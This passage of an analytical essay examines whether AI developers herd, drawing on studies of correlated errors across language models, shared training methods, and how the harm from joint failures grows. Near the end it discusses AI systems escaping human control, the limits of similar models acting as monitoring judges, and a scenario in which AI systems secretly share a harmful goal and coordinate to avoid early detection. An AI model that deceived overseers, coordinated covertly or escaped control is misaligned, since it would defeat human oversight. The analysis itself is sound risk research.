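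New AI laws give industry practice a larger role. According to Williams and Freund, laws in California, New York and the European Union build on the companies' voluntary frameworks. California requires large developers to publish a framework, explain how it takes account of the industry's best practices, and follow it. A company whose legally required framework included a competitor clause might therefore be able to weaken its safeguards to match a rival's without breaking its own rules. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, so changing its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't automatically change what the law requires of it. The European code of practice appears to let companies compare their security with that of openly available models, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows such comparisons for other safeguards.

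Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as arguing that companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. On that view, a company could follow every rule and industry custom and still be held liable.

### Who would be left to assign blame

These excuses depend on people surviving the disaster and deciding whom to blame. Keynes's banker still had depositors and colleagues to judge him after he was ruined, and Prince had a commission to question him. In September, Amodei described an AI disaster in which a swarm of agents takes over much of the internet and causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A disaster on that scale would still leave many courts, voters and investors to assign blame. Companies might then benefit from having failed together, or they might all suffer for it.

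A disaster that destroyed those institutions would leave nobody to forgive a company for taking part or reward one for refusing. A fund manager who avoids the crash strategy described earlier can hope for a reward only after a crash. If the crash also destroys the investors who would have rewarded him, his career depends only on the ordinary years, in which he trails his rivals. A leader who cared only about reputation would therefore ignore the worst disasters and have even less reason than the fund manager to hold back.

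Leaders of AI companies presumably care about their own lives too. How far this restrains them depends on whether they think stopping would reduce the danger. If five companies each create an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total is 4.9 per cent, and if one stops, the total falls to 3.9 per cent. But leaders who believe a less careful rival would take their company's place may conclude that stopping would leave the danger unchanged or increase it.

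## Whether AI developers' systems and bets would fail together

Even if AI developers copy one another, their systems might fail for different reasons. Some of the best evidence on this comes from tests in which many companies' language models answered the same questions, so researchers can check whether the models make the same mistakes.

### Wrong answers that match

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Much of their data comes from two leaderboards, which rank models by test score. Stanford's HELM leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and Hugging Face's had answers from 349 models to 12,032. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

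They counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. A HELM question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would give the same answer a third of the time. The actual rate was 60 per cent. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, which puts the chance rate at about 13 per cent, and the actual rate was 42 per cent.

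More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, the estimates imply that when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74 per cent. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, although they compared each model only with other companies' models of similar accuracy.

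Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. If 20 firms each interviewed a quarter of the applicants, chosen at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75 per cent would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so the figure doesn't measure shared error alone.

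### How much agreement is a coincidence

The chance rate assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely. Suppose instead that 70 per cent of mistaken models choose one of three wrong options and 15 per cent choose each of the other two. Two models choosing independently would then match 54 per cent of the time when both were wrong, not far below the 60 per cent on HELM. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses other models' wrong answers to estimate how likely each wrong option is. Even against this stricter baseline, models that seemed to produce their answers in similar ways were more likely to fail together.

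Unconnected models can also fail together because some questions are harder than others. If two such models each get 10 per cent of easy questions and 50 per cent of hard ones wrong, and half the questions are hard, each is wrong 30 per cent of the time. A researcher who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 9 per cent of questions, but the figure is 13 per cent. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for difficulty in much the same leaderboard data, most of the excess similarity disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

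However, researchers have to estimate how hard each question is from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, those models seemed unrelated, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. The similarity reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. If every available model has the same gap in its knowledge, researchers using this method will mistake questions that fall in the gap for hard ones.

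The difficulty of a question helps explain why models fail together, but it matters much less for predicting whether they will. A hospital that consults two models gets two wrong answers whether the question was hard for everyone or the models learned from the same faulty textbook.

How similar two models look also depends on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.74 over 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between Claude and Gemini over 62 other tasks was only 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90.

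### Metaphors about time

Models also give similar answers to open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models in *Artificial Hivemind*. When 25 of the models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared it to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across 100 questions, answers from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82 per cent, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for answers to unrelated questions.

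Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same question will look alike on this scale. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent had a similarity above 80 per cent. Pairs in the original study exceeded 80 per cent two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and the models gave more varied answers when asked to. However, in their own test of 15 newer models, they still found a strong common preference, with about 80 per cent of answers comparing time to a river.

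Jiang and colleagues did not ask people the questions they asked models, so their study can't show whether models are more alike than human writers. Wenger and Kenett, whom Kim and colleagues cite, compared the two on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

### Similarity without career concerns

Developers could produce similar models even if they didn't care how they compared with rivals. They train on much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common on the internet can end up in every model. *Three Ceilings* (2026) lists two further causes, distillation (training a model on another model's output) and companies' use of similar methods to make models helpful and safe. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with ability among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this later training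 may contribute to the similarity.

Distillation is copying, but a company can choose it because it is cheap and works well. No one's career benefits when a model picks the same wrong answer as a rival's model on a chemistry test. Matching errors are therefore poor evidence of reputational herding. They could still result from it indirectly, if leaders chose a common training method because they feared standing out and that method produced the errors.

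Buying models from different companies may give customers less protection than they expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the share of false claims that two models both accept as

*p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*,

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. Suppose each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims. If *ρ* is 0.36, both models accept 9.8 per cent of them. Lowering *ρ* to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent, while halving each model's error rate reduces it to 4.2 per cent.

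With one method of reading the internal states of 15 models that anyone can download, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose slightly.

Better models have been found to make more similar mistakes, but they may still fail together less often because they make fewer mistakes overall. *Three Ceilings* models a case in which developers remove each model's individual errors faster than the errors all models share. If a model's error rate falls from 20 to 5 per cent while the shared part of its errors rises from 30 to 80 per cent, shared errors fall from 6 to 4 per cent of all answers.

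### From exam mistakes to disasters

Correlations between pairs of models can't show how often all of them fail at once. Suppose three models answer four questions. In the first case, only one model misses each of the first three questions, a different model each time, and all three miss the fourth. In the second case, exactly two models miss each of the first three questions, a different pair each time, and all three get the fourth right. In both cases, every model gets half the questions wrong and every pair shares exactly one error. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

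Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure directly, using 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was about 2.1 per cent. Chen compares this with the similar difficulty that the models investors used to value collateralised debt obligations had with extreme losses. However, the estimate depends on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would count as a joint failure.

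Missing one exam problem in twenty is also very different from a rare disaster. Exams mostly test knowledge, whereas a disaster might depend on a model's safeguards, how it behaves when unmonitored, or who has stolen it. Two models could have the same gaps in chemistry but respond completely differently to a terrorist, or make unrelated exam errors but both be vulnerable to the same trick. The test results make shared disasters more plausible, but they don't give a probability.

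### The same large bets

Companies' training methods are more directly relevant. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe a standard way to train the most advanced general-purpose systems. Developers train a neural network on a vast amount of text, then show it examples of good answers, and finally reward it for answers that people rate highly. Most companies use some form of this last step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It works only if the raters can recognise a bad answer. If models become too capable for people to judge, every company that depends on such ratings will have the same problem.

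Developers usually combine several safety techniques, hoping that one will work where another fails. If ten techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail under the same conditions, the chance remains 10 per cent. Dung and Mai considered how seven techniques would fare under seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded, from reasoning and not from tests, that the techniques share many weaknesses.

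One weakness they discuss is that a company may be unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, such as accepting a less capable model. Competition makes this more likely to happen at several companies at once. Safety techniques might differ between companies and still fail at the same time because competitive pressure kept every company from using them properly.

Spending on data centres is another shared bet, since the leaders of Google and Meta have both preferred building too much computing capacity to building too little. If only one company overbuilds, it can rent its spare computers to rivals that need them, but if they all overbuild, they will be looking for customers at the same time and rents will fall, much as gilt prices fell when many pension funds had to sell. The developers wouldn't necessarily all go bankrupt, because the same fall in demand could ruin a company that depends on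 new investment but only reduce profits at one with a large advertising business.

Fewer companies have made a clearly different technical bet. When Elon Musk announced xAI, he suggested that it might concentrate on science and mathematics, but the company went on to build a general chatbot like its rivals'. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 changed when it would train its next model, not the basic method. Dung and Mai describe a more radical alternative, Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. It would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, so it might avoid some dangers of systems that act independently. Smaller technical changes may not be enough. Goel and colleagues found signs that replacing the transformer, the usual design for language models, with Mamba might do little to vary models' mistakes.

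None of this shows that companies chose the common method because they feared standing out. Researchers published much of the method and it produced better models, so even a company that did not care about its rivals' opinions would have had good reason to adopt it. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, predicts something closer to harmful herding in the online discussion *homogeneity vs heterogeneity in ai takeoff scenarios*. He expects many organisations to copy what others have done even after it has proved unsafe, which would be herding if they did so despite their own evidence of danger.

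### Many failures or any failure

Whether similarity among AI developers is dangerous depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. In the earlier example of ten firms, each with a 2 per cent yearly chance of ruin, at least one fails in 18.3 per cent of years if the risks are independent, but in only 2 per cent if they share a single risk. The table applies these figures to AI developers and counts the harm from one failure as 1.

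| How harm grows | Average yearly harm, independent risks | Average yearly harm, one shared risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each failure adds the same harm | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Harm grows with the square of the number of failures | 0.24 | 2.00 |
| One failure does all the harm there is to do | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The middle row resembles banking, where joint failures do extra damage. It also fits many ordinary uses of AI. If one company's model stops working or starts giving bad medical advice, a hospital can switch to another, but not if all the models have the same fault. Financial markets are another example. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies trading by AI agents and finds that similar behaviour can leave a risk that spreading investments across agents cannot remove.

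The last row applies to disasters that a single system can cause. If one model gave a terrorist working instructions for a pandemic, it would matter little whether nine others would have done the same. The same would be true if one system escaped human control and was too powerful to stop. In these cases, ten different designs create ten separate chances of catastrophe, so a company that tries an unusual method may add more to the total danger than one that copies its rivals.

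Other companies' systems might also help contain a system that had escaped. Suppose they would succeed unless at least five of the ten developers' systems failed in the same year. That would happen less than once in a million years if the risks were independent, but once in fifty years if the developers shared one risk. Independence is therefore much safer even when a disaster starts with a single system, provided the remaining systems can be relied on to stop it.

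The comparison also assumes that each company's own risk stays at 2 per cent. If one failure is enough to cause a disaster, a common design is still safer than ten independent ones unless copying raises each company's risk more than about ninefold. Even at 2 per cent a year, though, a common design has a one-in-three chance of causing a disaster within twenty years.

### Whether similarity helps safety research

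Some people welcome the similarity of AI systems for a more practical reason. Safety researchers can study one kind of system instead of ten. If they find a way to detect deception inside one company's transformer, they can try it on other companies' transformers, and a single discovery might protect the whole industry. If every company used a different design, each would need its own safety research, which small companies might not be able to afford.

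Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if every firm uses the same hiring algorithm, discrimination may be easier to find and remove than if the results come from many algorithms acting together. They also point out that a common algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs, so it needn't increase unemployment, though it may change who is unemployed. They think critics have exaggerated the dangers of using one algorithm, but they accept that a varied group of algorithms can provide better information. That advantage matters more for AI safety, where the aim is to find faults that nobody yet knows about.

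Similar systems are less useful for checking one another. According to Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, a failure that affects every system can look like confirmation, because all the systems give the same answer and none reports a problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of *k* models judging other models' work was worth about *k*/(1 + 0.391(*k* − 1)) independent judges. Nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. Using models from different developers doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, and differences between model families did not explain the shared errors.

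Gorbett and colleagues show how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A researcher asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72, then whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. But if both answer no to the first question and yes to the second, their answers are consistent and confident but wrong, and the check misses the error. When the researchers compared models' written answers, as many as 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

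Hubinger thinks similarity could also remove early warnings. If AI systems were secretly pursuing the same harmful goal, they might all wait until they could succeed by acting together, so people would never see one of them try and fail. Another participant doubts that systems trained for different tasks would share such a goal. He also expects some systems to deceive people over smaller matters first, or to hide their aims so badly that developers would notice during training.

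Developers could keep much of the research benefit of a common design while using checks that are less alike. Gradient Institute recommends combining AI judges with human review and fixed rules where possible. Human review and fixed rules are less likely to miss the same errors as a model, though people can also miss errors in work they don't fully understand. They are also slower and more expensive than asking another model, so a company that relied on them when its rivals didn't would spend more time and money.
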